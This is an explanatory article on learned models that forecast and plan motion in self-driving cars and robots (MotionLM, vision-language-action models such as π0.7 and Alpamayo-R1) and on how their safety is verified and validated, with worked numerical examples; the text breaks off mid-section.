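# Large models that predict and control motion in robots and self-driving cars, and how their safety is validated

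## What the models predict and what validation must show

Large neural networks now produce much of the motion of self-driving cars and newer robots. In a car, they predict where other road users will go and choose the car's path. In a robot arm or humanoid, they turn camera images and an instruction into joint movements. Many have the same basic design as the language models behind chatbots. Validating such a model means gathering evidence that the motion it produces is safe enough for a stated use, which requires more than measuring how often its predictions are correct.

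### Four jobs in one second

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 40 km/h down a street with parked cars on both sides, and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them 18 metres ahead. The car covers 11.1 metres every second, and if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second each second, it needs 10.3 metres to stop once braking begins. If braking begins half a second after she appears, the car stops after 15.8 metres, about two metres short of her. If it begins after a full second, the car needs 21.4 metres to stop and hits her at roughly 23 km/h.

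The system has four jobs to do in that time. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, including where a person is and which way she is moving. For the first few tenths of a second, the sensors may detect only her head and a shoulder. Forecasting estimates where she and everyone else will be over the next few seconds. She might walk on, freeze or jump back, so a useful forecast covers several possible futures and gives each a probability. Planning uses those forecasts to choose the car's own path. The car could brake hard or swerve, but swerving is a bad option if a van is coming the other way. Control then calculates the steering angle and brake pressure needed to follow the plan, given the road surface and the car's load.

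SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the industry's standard vocabulary, divides the work a little differently. It defines a "dynamic driving task" that includes steering, speed control, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights and signals, but not choosing the destination. Forecasting has no separate entry, perhaps because human drivers do it without noticing. People who write driving software have had to treat it as a separate and difficult problem.

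It is useful to distinguish the four jobs even when one network does all of them, because a failure in each needs a different repair. A collision with this pedestrian could come from a detector that missed her, a forecast that she would wait at the kerb, a planner that accepted too small a gap, or brakes that responded late. A bystander could not tell these failures apart. The planner may also have gone wrong well before she appeared, by choosing to drive at 40 km/h beside a row of parked cars.

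A robot arm that hands a mug to a person has the same four jobs. It must find the mug, its handle and the person's hand; forecast where the hand will be when the arm gets there; plan a path that keeps the mug upright and clear of the person's face; and control the joints and grip, including when to let go. The big difference from driving, where any contact is a failure, is that a handover requires contact with the right force and timing.

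Contact is also difficult to observe. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robot systems, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, its friction and the state of contact uncertain. In their example, a robot is told to find a cup, wash it and put it down somewhere, but its gripper closes without securing the cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been a poor one for that cup, or the movement may have come too late. An engineer cannot tell which from the missed grasp alone and needs evidence from each component.

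### Terms

An agent, in this field, is any moving participant in a scene: a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian. The ego vehicle is the one that the system under discussion is driving. A trajectory is a sequence of future positions, often with headings, at fixed time steps. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned driving systems, write it as a list of waypoints:

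$$\{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{\Phi}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the number of future steps and $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position at step $i$. With half-second steps and $\Phi = 8$, the list covers four seconds. For a car that holds 40 km/h on a straight road, the forward positions are 5.6, 11.1, 16.7 and so on up to 44.4 metres. For the emergency stop with half a second's delay, they are 5.6, 10.4, 13.7 and 15.5 metres, then 15.8 metres for the last four steps.

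Waypoints can represent both a pedestrian's predicted path and the ego vehicle's plan, so the two are easy to confuse. A forecast can be right or wrong about what someone else does, but a plan is what the car is about to do. It can match what a human driver would have done at almost every step and still be dangerous at a critical one. Some models skip waypoints and output steering, throttle and brake values directly. Others choose from a finite list of small movements, called motion tokens, much as a language model chooses words.

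A policy is the function that maps observations to actions, and in the systems discussed here it is a neural network. Developers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded expert behaviour, such as hours of human driving or of people steering a robot arm by remote control. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, using a numerical reward that measures how well each attempt went. To learn to handle a pedestrian stepping out from between cars, an imitation learning system needs recordings of such events, and ordinary driving contains few of them. A reinforcement learning system needs a place where failures are harmless, usually a simulator, and a person must decide how heavily to penalise a near miss compared with a late arrival.

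Most of the recent networks are transformers. In each layer, a transformer updates every element of its input with information from all the others, using weights that it computes from the input. The elements can be words, patches of an image or the past positions of agents, which made it easy to extend the design from text to traffic. A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a foundation model for images and text that developers have adapted to output motion.

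In an open-loop test, an engineer feeds the model a recording and compares its predicted trajectory with what happened, without carrying out the prediction. Even if the model would have braked too late for a pedestrian, the recorded car still stops in time and the next frame is unchanged. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions take effect in a simulator or on a real machine, so if it brakes late, the pedestrian is closer in the next image and the model must respond to that. Real operation is always closed-loop. Gao and colleagues build their survey around the point that a robot's actions change both its surroundings and what it can observe next.

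### Who is driving, and where

How much a model has to get right on its own depends on the job its developer gives it. Part of that job is the operational design domain (ODD), which Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, describes as when and where a feature "is specifically designed to function". An ODD might be traffic jams on motorways, or the mapped centre of one city in dry weather below 60 km/h. A claim that a system is safe means little without a stated ODD. The car described earlier, for example, may be adequate on streets without parking.

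SAE International also defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and two of them matter most here. At Level 2, supervised assistance, the system steers and controls speed continuously while the human driver remains fully responsible. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes this level as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 4, the system is fully responsible for driving within limited service areas. This allows driverless operation, in which any people on board neither drive nor stand ready to take over. A Level 4 system must therefore also handle its own breakdowns, for instance by stopping the car somewhere reasonably safe.

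A level of driving automation applies to the feature in use. SAE International's 2021 edition of the *Taxonomy and Definitions* explains that one car can offer several features at different levels. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment. Levels also describe roles, whatever people do in practice, so someone who stops watching the road while the car holds its own speed still has the role of driver.

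The same network, planning the same trajectory, can require different evidence of safety depending on whether a driver supervises it. With supervision, the safety case can count the driver as a backup who may brake for the pedestrian if the system does not, provided there is evidence that drivers keep watching. Driverless operation has no such backup, so the evidence must show that the system is safe on its own.

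### From separate modules to large learned models

For a long time engineers developed a separate module for each of the four jobs and connected the modules through hand-designed interfaces. Anyone checking such a system can inspect its intermediate outputs, such as the list of detected objects or the forecast. Hu and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this design. Hand-written rules fail in rare and complicated scenes, and errors pass from one module to the next, so a little noise in perception can lead to a bad plan. Learned alternatives date back to the late 1980s, when ALVINN steered a vehicle from camera images with a small neural network. In 2018 Waymo's ChauffeurNet imitated recorded expert driving, and UniAD later combined perception, forecasting and planning in a single network. VLAs then added language in both cars and robots. Among robot VLAs, Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023,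 became the template for later ones. Learning everything together removes the hand-designed interfaces, and with them much of what an engineer could inspect. Hu and colleagues list opacity and fragility in rare situations among the main faults of networks that go straight from images to actions.

By late 2026 driverless cars are an ordinary sight in parts of the United States. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, operates in 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), which lists Zoox and Tesla as rivals. Waymo's post *From the road* (2026) announced on 14 October that its service was open to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Many privately owned cars also have supervised driver assistance. It is harder to judge how far robots that use learned models have progressed. Their models draw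 on the same advances, but Gao and colleagues still list generalization, reliable tracking of the state of a task, safety and recovery from failure among the fundamental challenges. They argue that robustness and autonomy should be measured in each system rather than assumed.

### Verification and validation

Engineers usually distinguish verification from validation as NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* does. Verification shows that a product meets each of its written "shall" requirements, while validation shows that it accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Part of the purpose of a machine that moves among people is to avoid hurting them, so validation must test whether the specified behaviour is safe enough in real use. IEEE's *System Validation* notes that a system can pass every verification check and still fail validation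 if the requirements were wrong or incomplete.

On the street with the parked cars, a car can meet its specification and still hit a pedestrian. Suppose the specification requires that, at 40 km/h, the car start braking within one second of a pedestrian coming into view, and stop for any pedestrian who comes into view 25 metres ahead or more. Engineers run the test a thousand times on a track, and the car stops after 21.4 metres each time, which completes verification. On the real street, though, pedestrians come into view at 18 metres, because that is where the gap between the parked cars is, and the car hits them. Faster reactions would help, and so would a requirement to slow down. At 30 km/h, with the same one-second delay and the same brakes, the car stops in 14.1 metres. Engineers would have to examine the street to find this problem, because no amount of testing against the original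 requirement would reveal it.

Learned models make validation harder because a reviewer cannot compare their rules with the specification line by line, as is possible with a planner written by hand. If a network trained on recordings drives cautiously beside parked cars, it learned to do so from its data, and no written rule states that behaviour. Requirements therefore have to address the behaviour of the whole machine, and the evidence has to come largely from observing it in tests and then in use.

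Regulators take a similar view. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and keep monitoring performance after deployment, according to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) from the Emirates news agency WAM. Virtual test tools must also meet credibility criteria.

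Work on a learned motion model has seven steps. The early steps are mostly cheaper than the later ones, and developers return to an earlier step after a bad result at any point.

1. State the safety claim: which machine, in which ODD, with how much risk, and under which traffic or workplace rules.
2. Score the model's predictions against recorded driving, in open loop.
3. If the model also gives reasons for its motion in words, test whether those reasons have anything to do with the motion.
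4. Run the policy in closed-loop simulation, and estimate how often the rare failures happen.
5. For a robot, repeat the tests on physical hardware, where friction, contact and worn parts come into play.
6. Add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks plans while the machine is operating and can step in when one is unsafe.
7. After release, measure what happens on the road and compare it with what human drivers do in similar conditions.

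## Predicting road users' motion one token at a time

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a word or part of a word and adding it to the text so far. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), from Waymo, applies the same procedure to traffic. It predicts the movements of several road users over the next eight seconds as sequences of motion tokens, half a second at a time. Later models for forecasting, planning and traffic simulation use much of this design.

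Many earlier forecasting models predicted each road user's motion separately. Suppose a car is about to turn across a cyclist's path. Considered separately, the car will most likely turn and the cyclist will most likely ride on. Each forecast is reasonable, but together they describe a collision, which rarely happens because one of the two gives way. A planner needs a joint forecast, which assigns probabilities to combinations of motions, such as the car waiting while the cyclist goes, or the reverse.

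### Turning movement into tokens

MotionLM has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in the map, the state of the traffic lights and the last second of each road user's motion, and condenses them into a short list of vectors. It works from the output of perception and receives no camera images, so a pedestrian whom the detector has missed is missing from the forecast too. The decoder then generates the movements. To train it, engineers first translate recorded trajectories into tokens:

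1. Shift and rotate each trajectory so that the agent starts at the origin facing forward, and read off its position every half second.
2. Compute the displacement since the previous position and round each of its two coordinates to one of 128 evenly spaced values between −18 and +18 metres. Eighteen metres in half a second is about 130 km/h, which covers more than 99% of the dataset.
3. Keep only the change from the previous displacement. This is the "Verlet" rule, named after a method for simulating motion in physics, and under it a zero token repeats the last displacement. Speeds change little in half a second, so 13 values per coordinate are enough.
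4. Number the combinations. Thirteen times thirteen gives 169 tokens, against 16,384 without the Verlet rule.

The emergency stop described earlier, from 40 km/h with half a second's delay, shows how this works. We assume that the rounded values are one unit of 0.28 metres apart and that a token can change the displacement by up to six units in either direction. At 40 km/h, the car covers about 20 units per half second.

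| Time (s) | Actual position (m) | Token (change in units) | New displacement (units) | Position rebuilt from tokens (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.56 | 0 | 20 | 5.60 |
| 1.0 | 10.36 | −3 | 17 | 10.36 |
| 1.5 | 13.67 | −5 | 12 | 13.72 |
| 2.0 | 15.47 | −6 | 6 | 15.40 |
| 2.5 | 15.84 | −4 | 2 | 15.96 |
| 3.0 | 15.84 | −2 | 0 | 15.96 |

The rebuilt path is never more than 12 centimetres off, because each token also corrects the rounding error left by the one before. However, the stop uses the largest change in the vocabulary. On the same assumption, braking harder than about 6.7 metres per second each second would require a larger change, and the rebuilt car's braking would lag behind the real car's for a step or two.

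A network that predicts motion from a fixed list of tokens gives every token a probability at each step. It can therefore put 60% on "carry on" and 30% on "brake hard", with almost nothing in between. A network that outputs a single position tends to average the two and predict gentle braking, which may be something no driver would do in that situation.

Like a language model, the network is trained to give a high probability to the recorded next token, given the recorded tokens before it. In use, it continues from tokens it generated itself, which it never does in training, so its errors can compound.

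### Who reacts to whom, and when

Let $S$ be the scene, $a_t^n$ the token of agent $n$ at step $t$, and $A_t$ the tokens of all $N$ agents at that step. MotionLM computes the probability of a joint future over $T$ steps as

$$p(A_1,\dots,A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(A_t \mid A_{<t}, S), \qquad p(A_t \mid A_{<t}, S) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

The first equation splits the future into steps, each of which depends on everything that has already happened. The second makes the important assumption that agents choose independently within a step. Each agent responds to what the others did up to half a second ago, but not to what they are choosing now. Seff and colleagues justify this with human reaction times, since a driver generally needs at least 500 milliseconds to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes.

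For two agents over eight seconds at two steps per second, the network produces 2 × 16 = 32 tokens. At each of the 16 steps, it draws one token for the turning car and one for the cyclist, then adds both to the history before drawing the next pair. If the cyclist speeds up in the third step, the car can respond in the fourth. The predicted agents collided in 2.9% of validation scenes when they could respond to each other in this way, and in 4.0% when they could not.

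The independence assumption leaves out coordination within the half second. Suppose that in recordings of two cars waiting at an all-way stop, exactly one sets off first, and each car does so half the time. A model that independently gives each car a 50% chance of starting will start both in a quarter of its samples and neither in another quarter. This does little harm at a stop line, because the cars have barely moved by the time they can respond to each other. Two cars moving into the same gap from opposite sides at motorway speed have less room to correct. The assumption also fails when agents respond together to something missing from the model's inputs, such as a siren.

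Philion, Peng and Fidler, in *Trajeglish*, dropped it. In their model the agents choose in turn within each step, so that the second agent's probabilities take account of the first agent's choice:

$$p(A_t \mid A_{<t}, S) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(a_t^n \mid a_t^1,\dots,a_t^{n-1}, A_{<t}, S)$$

They found that road users' choices within a step generally depend only weakly on each other. The order in which road users choose also matters, although nothing in the traffic determines it. When their model controlled one vehicle and the others replayed a recording, the vehicle stayed closer to its recorded path if it chose last than if it chose first. When it chose first, it behaved much as if the model did not account for interaction within the step.

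### From many samples to a few futures

Choosing among 169 tokens 32 times gives about $10^{71}$ possible joint futures, too many to list in search of the most likely one. Engineers instead sample many complete futures, called rollouts, and group similar ones. Seff and colleagues trained eight copies of their network and drew 512 rollouts from each. They clustered two rollouts together only if both agents' paths were close, and reduced the set to six joint futures. They used each cluster's share of the rollouts as its probability.

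Suppose the car yields to the cyclist in 640 of 1,000 rollouts, passes in front of her in 310, and does something else, such as stopping halfway, in 50. The planner then receives a 64% probability that the car yields, a 31% probability that it passes, and a few unlikely alternatives, with a representative pair of trajectories for each outcome.

A small sample easily misses rare behaviour. A future with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32 rollouts and a 99% chance in 512. Even if it appears, the clustering may still discard it, because it keeps only six futures. A rare future may be the dangerous one, so a safety engineer has reason to look at the discarded rollouts as well.

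### Forecasting reactions to the ego vehicle

A planner must predict how other road users would respond to each of its options. Because MotionLM generates tokens in chronological order, an engineer can fix the ego vehicle's tokens, for instance to represent an immediate turn, and sample only the other road users' tokens. In one example from Seff and colleagues, the model predicted that a pedestrian would most likely cross. When they fixed the turning vehicle's path, the model predicted that he would wait.

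Another version reveals the fixed vehicle's whole future to the other agents from the start. On a standard accuracy score, it improved by 8.2% on forecasts made without information about that future, while the version that respects time order improved by 3.7%. Yet the more accurate version is worse for planning. For example, suppose the ego vehicle is stopped behind another car. In recordings, when the car behind moves off, the car in front has nearly always moved too. A model that is given in advance the ego vehicle's move forward therefore predicts that the car in front will get out of the way, so a plan that would cause a rear-end collision on the road looks safe.

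Time order prevents that mistake, but the forecast is still not a true causal intervention. To intervene, in the technical sense, is to make the ego vehicle act regardless of the reasons drivers normally have for acting. The model's training data only shows drivers acting for their own reasons. Suppose that drivers in the data often edged into a junction after someone waved them through, and that the model's inputs do not include hand gestures. The model would learn that people give way when a car edges forward, and it would forecast the same response for a planner that edges forward without a wave. The wave is an unobserved confounder, meaning that it influences both the action and the response but is missing from the data. More recordings of the same kind would not solve this problem. Seff and colleagues say that they do not claim to model causal relationships.

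So conditional forecasts are least trustworthy when the planner evaluates an action that human drivers take only for reasons the model cannot observe. Evidence about those cases has to come from a source other than the forecaster.

### More data, larger models or more samples

MotionLM was trained on a public dataset of about 570 hours of driving. A version with 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) overfitted and scored below the one with 9 million. Two years later, in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) again compared model sizes, using nearly 800 times as much driving. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours from Waymo vehicles driven by humans. Each model used five seconds of history to forecast the motion of eight agents over the next eleven seconds.

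Their main measure was the training loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that really came next. For each of seven computing budgets they looked for the combination of model size and number of training examples with the lowest loss. The best model size $N$ and number of examples $D$ grew with the budget $C$ roughly as

$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}$$

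With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times larger and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Extrapolating far would be risky, because the exponents have margins of error of 0.08 and 0.06, and the largest compute budget is little more than a hundred times the smallest.

The best forecasting models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to cover the less common manoeuvres, and because driving probably requires less stored knowledge than language. Neither explanation has been tested directly yet. The result helps carmakers because a small network can run on a computer in the vehicle. It also makes collecting examples of unusual driving more valuable, and recordings of other road users can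 help with this. A model trained only on the road users around Waymo's vehicles could still predict the motion of the Waymo vehicle itself, and ten miles of observing others were worth two to three miles of the vehicle's own driving.

The loss did not keep falling at the same rate. A curve with a floor, $L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$ with negative $b$, fitted much better than one without. The floor $L_\infty$ might reflect real uncertainty. Nobody can tell from a driver's last five seconds whether she will turn left, so a model can at best estimate the probability, and a planner has to allow for several possible futures. But the floor might also come from the study itself. Baniodeh and colleagues think the most likely contributors are the limited amount of data, the overlap between examples and the basic description of the scene. The overlap was large because successive 16-second examples started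 only 1.5 seconds apart. The scene description followed the public dataset, so cues such as a pedestrian's glance were probably lost before the model could use them. The study cannot separate these explanations.

Computing power can also be used to draw more samples, or rollouts, from a trained model. The same study compared three model sizes with 8 to 1,024 rollouts each. A small model with many rollouts could match a larger model with few, but each added rollout helped less, and beyond a certain amount of computing power the larger model gave better results for the same computation. A moving car has limited time to run a larger model or produce more rollouts. MotionLM took 20 milliseconds to produce 16 rollouts for two agents and 138 milliseconds to produce 256. A car at 40 km/h travels about a metre and a half in 138 milliseconds.

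Lower loss went with better open-loop accuracy, and with fewer failures in closed-loop simulation.

### Other vocabularies, and forecasts without tokens

Much of the work since MotionLM has changed the vocabulary. Philion and colleagues built theirs from many recorded movements with a method they call k-disks, which repeatedly picks a movement at random and discards all the others very close to it. Their 384 tokens include changes of heading and reproduce recorded motion to within about a centimetre on average. Larger vocabularies are now common. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) uses 2,048 tokens, each a half-second piece of trajectory, and builds them following SMART and CAT-K, two widely used traffic models.

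A vocabulary taken from data wastes few tokens but can lack rare movements, which an agent then cannot make. A vocabulary built by rule covers more movements but includes many tokens that no road user needs. *TrajTok* combines the two methods, generating candidate tokens by rule and then filtering them against data. It won Waymo's 2025 simulated-agents challenge, in which a model controls the road users in a recorded scene and is scored on how closely their behaviour resembles real driving.

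Tokens are no longer the obvious choice for short forecasts. In Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge, which MotionLM led in 2023, models predict up to six weighted joint futures for two interacting agents over eight seconds. The 2025 winner, *Parallel ModeSeq* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), uses no motion tokens. It directly outputs six pairs of continuous trajectories, with a confidence for each pair, so it needs neither sampling nor clustering. Its mean average precision was 0.295, against MotionLM's 0.218 (higher is better), although Waymo has revised its metrics since, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. It missed in 38% of scenes, meaning that none of its six futures was close enough to what both agents did. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal contest for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

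Diffusion models, another alternative, refine random noise over many small steps into trajectories for all agents at once. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) combined one with a world model, a network trained on raw lidar to predict how the scene will change. They argue that a list of boxes and lane lines omits why a driver slows at a blind corner. Their results support this. In simulated scenes where much of the traffic was hidden from the ego vehicle, agents generated from trajectories alone had a 58% collision rate, compared with 15% for AutoWorld. This fits the suspicion that a thin description of the scene accounts for part of the floor in Waymo's scaling study.

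The leading methods score almost the same on the simulated-agents benchmark. In the comparison by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, SMART scores 0.781, TrajTok 0.785 and AutoWorld 0.787. Differences this small are little help in choosing a model, and the score does not measure safety. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a SMART model had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate than policies that learned mainly by driving against copies of themselves.

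### Fine-tuning with rewards

A model that imitates recorded driving also imitates its faults. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) found speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes of nuPlan, a public planning dataset. To correct for this, they first train a model to predict the next token, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, as is done with many chatbots. During fine-tuning, one copy of the model controls the ego vehicle and keeps learning, while a frozen copy controls the other road users. The reward is a score for comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit, but it is zero if the vehicle collides or leaves the road.

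Tang and colleagues' first attempt made the planner faster and more law-abiding but slightly worse at avoiding collisions, lowering its collision score from 94.8 to 93.9 out of 100. They traced this to the standard algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of trajectories for the same scene, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's spread. For example, two safe trajectories in one scene might earn 0.90 and 0.92 because one is a little smoother, while in another scene one trajectory earns 0.90 and the other crashes and earns 0. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1, so a small difference in smoothness counts as much as a crash. Nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, so comfort dominated the training. Tang and colleagues then divided every group by the same constant instead. This makes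 the crash in the example count 45 times as much as the difference in smoothness, and in their experiments the collision score rose to 97.3.

The frozen copy is a weak point because it learned from recordings and has the same problem with the unseen wave. If it gives way too readily, fine-tuning will reward the planner for pushing in. Tang and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, and they call for rigorous validation before any use on real roads.

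Developers of simulated traffic use the same approach with different rewards. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) applies GRPO with a reward that includes safety, and explores most where the model is least certain of the next token. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the benchmark's own realism score as the reward. This is a direct way to raise the score, but it makes the score weaker independent evidence that the traffic is realistic.

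## Turning images and instructions into motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink", and produces movements for the machine that carries the cameras. MotionLM, by contrast, starts from a list of objects that a separate perception system has detected. Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that answers questions about pictures in words.

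### From answers to movements

A VLM cuts each image into small squares, turns each square into a vector, and processes these vectors together with the words of the question as one sequence. It generates its answer one token at a time. To make a VLA, developers add an input for the machine's own state, such as its joint angles or recent speed, and an output for motion. They then train the network on recordings that pair images and instructions with the movements somebody made. Starting from a VLM reduces the amount of robot data needed, which is slow to collect. For example, a network that has learned from the web what a stapler looks like can recognise one without any robot recordings, though it may still need them to learn to pick one up.

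The simplest way for a model to produce motion is to generate it as tokens, as it does with text. RT-2 rounded each number in a robot command to one of 256 levels and generated each level as a token. Training works the same way as for text, but the sequences become long. Two six-joint arms with grippers need 14 numbers per command, so one second of motion at 50 commands per second takes 700 tokens. Successive commands are also nearly identical, so the model can reach a low training loss largely by copying the previous one.

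Compressed tokenisers reduce both problems. FAST, from 2025, takes an action chunk, a short block of future commands, and describes each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as JPEG does with the brightness of a picture. It rounds the size of each wave, which removes most of the weak ones, and gives each common combination of the remaining numbers its own token. A smooth reach takes fewer tokens than a jerky movement. The rounding can also remove small corrections that the robot needs for tasks such as threading a cable through a hole. *ActionCodec2* (2026) presents a tokeniser for streaming.

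Many current VLAs produce the final motion without tokens. Their developers attach an action expert, a smaller transformer that takes in the VLM's internal vectors and outputs a whole chunk of actions as continuous numbers. They usually train it with flow matching, which the US robotics company Physical Intelligence describes as a variant of diffusion.

### Denoising one action chunk

Write a recorded chunk as one long list of numbers, $a$. For each training example, the developer's code draws a list of random numbers $\varepsilon$ of the same length, picks a level $s$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

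$$a_s = s\,a + (1-s)\,\varepsilon$$

At $s = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $s = 1$ it is the recorded motion. The network $v$ receives the mixture, the level and the observation $o$ (images, instruction and machine state). It has to output the direction that leads from the noise to the recording, and the loss measures how far off it is, averaged over recordings, noise and levels:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v(a_s, s, o) - (a - \varepsilon)\rVert^2$$

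In use there is no recording. The machine starts from fresh noise, computes a direction, moves the numbers a little way along it, and repeats until $s$ reaches 1:

$$a_{s+\delta} = a_s + \delta\, v(a_s, s, o)$$

Suppose a gripper has to get past a bottle to reach a mug. It passes on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the other half. We represent the side with a single number, −1 for left and +1 for right. The table shows how this number changes over five steps of $\delta = 0.2$, for a network that has learned the average direction exactly.

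| Level $s$ | Current value | Direction from the network | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 1.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 2.02 | 1.00 |

At first the value moves towards the middle, because a value that is almost pure noise could have come from either side. As the noise shrinks, the value fits the right-hand demonstrations more closely and ends at +1. If it had started at −0.50, it would have ended at −1. A network trained to output the best single number would give 0 and send the gripper into the bottle.

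The 700 numbers in a real chunk are correlated. The action expert relates every time step to every other, so a chunk that starts to the left of the bottle stays on that side.

### What a longer chunk costs

A network that planned one command at a time could respond to every new image, but its movements would often be jerky. One draw of noise might send the gripper left and the next might send it right, so it would waver in front of the bottle. Planning a chunk of commands together commits the robot to one side. It also gives a large network time to compute, because the robot can carry out one chunk while the network prepares the next. However, new images don't affect the motion while a chunk is being carried out.

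*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent Physical Intelligence model that generates commands in chunks of 50, enough for one second of motion on most of its robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the next computation starts. Suppose a person about to take a mug from the robot pulls her hand away just after the cameras have supplied the images for one chunk. If the robot carries out 25 commands, the network receives new images half a second later. It may then need up to 240 milliseconds to compute, the longest delay simulated in training, so the arm can keep heading for the old position for up to 0.74 seconds. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 37 centimetres in that time. With 15 commands, the delay is up to 0.54 seconds and the distance 27 centimetres. One pair of arms takes only 20 commands per second, so 25 commands last 1.25 seconds even before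 any computing time.

The robot can jolt when it switches from one chunk of commands to the next, because it keeps moving while the network computes. Physical Intelligence introduced real-time action chunking in June 2025 to smooth this transition. The network receives the commands that the robot will carry out during the computation and continues the motion from there. This doesn't change the reaction time, so a smooth movement may still depend on old images. To measure the reaction time, a tester has to change the scene during a movement and time the response.

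### Two robot models

π0.7 has about five billion parameters, four billion of them in a backbone that started as Google's open Gemma 3 model and 860 million in the action expert. It accepts up to four camera views, each with up to six frames taken a second apart. During training, the backbone learns to predict FAST tokens while the action expert learns flow matching. Ai and colleagues block the expert's training signal from changing the backbone, because predicting tokens trains the backbone more stably.

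Besides an instruction, the prompt can include a desired speed, a quality grade from 1 to 5, a label for mistakes, and a picture, generated by a separate image model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The labels allow training on poor demonstrations and on failed attempts by earlier models. In use, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Without the labels, the model did worse on every task in the comparison, especially in successes per hour. The rest of the data comes from many kinds of robot in laboratories and homes, from videos people filmed from their own viewpoint, and from the web.

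On tasks from its training data, such as making espresso and folding boxes, π0.7 roughly matched models that the company had specialised for each task. Ai and colleagues also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data, where it carried out sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of heavier, longer arms, for which the training data included no laundry recordings, about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts by remote control. It could also use an air fryer, another task new to it, when a person coached it through the steps in words.

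The company ran these tests itself, and Ai and colleagues concede that the breadth of their data makes it difficult to quantify how new an instruction is. A kitchen can be new even if everything in it resembles something in the recordings. Physical Intelligence describes only the "first signs" of recombining skills, and The Decoder's headline, *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, is similarly reserved. A success rate also means little without the number of trials.

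In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to other developers over the internet. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), most early applications ran the model in the cloud, and some had trouble with their network connection. A network adds a delay to the robot's reaction time, and that delay can change from one minute to the next.

Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, is a VLA based on Gemini 2.0, and a version released that June runs on the robot's own computer. Gemini Robotics-ER handles what the company calls embodied reasoning. Its successor ER 2, from July 2026, follows live video, tracks the progress of a task and coordinates several robots. If a robot walks away from a half-loaded dishwasher, this division lets an engineer check whether the reasoning model marked the task as finished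 or the VLA failed to carry out the next movement.

### Alpamayo-R1, from cameras to a path

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) applies a similar design to a car, and has the network write a short explanation before it plans. One plan takes four steps:

1. The cameras supply images, in most experiments from a wide and a telephoto camera that both face forward. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 10 squares, or 160 tokens.
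2. The backbone, a VLM named Cosmos-Reason, takes in these tokens and the car's recent motion. It generates a "chain of causation", a sentence or two that gives a driving decision and its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is stepping out.
3. The action expert starts from noise and refines 64 pairs of numbers. Each pair is an acceleration and a curvature for one tenth of a second, so the plan covers 6.4 seconds.
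4. A simple vehicle model turns the pairs into a path.

The curvature $\kappa$ is one divided by the radius of the turn. With acceleration $a_i$, speed $v_i$, heading $\theta_i$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds, the vehicle model computes

$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{i+1} = \theta_i + \kappa_i v_i\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_i a_i\,\Delta t^2$$

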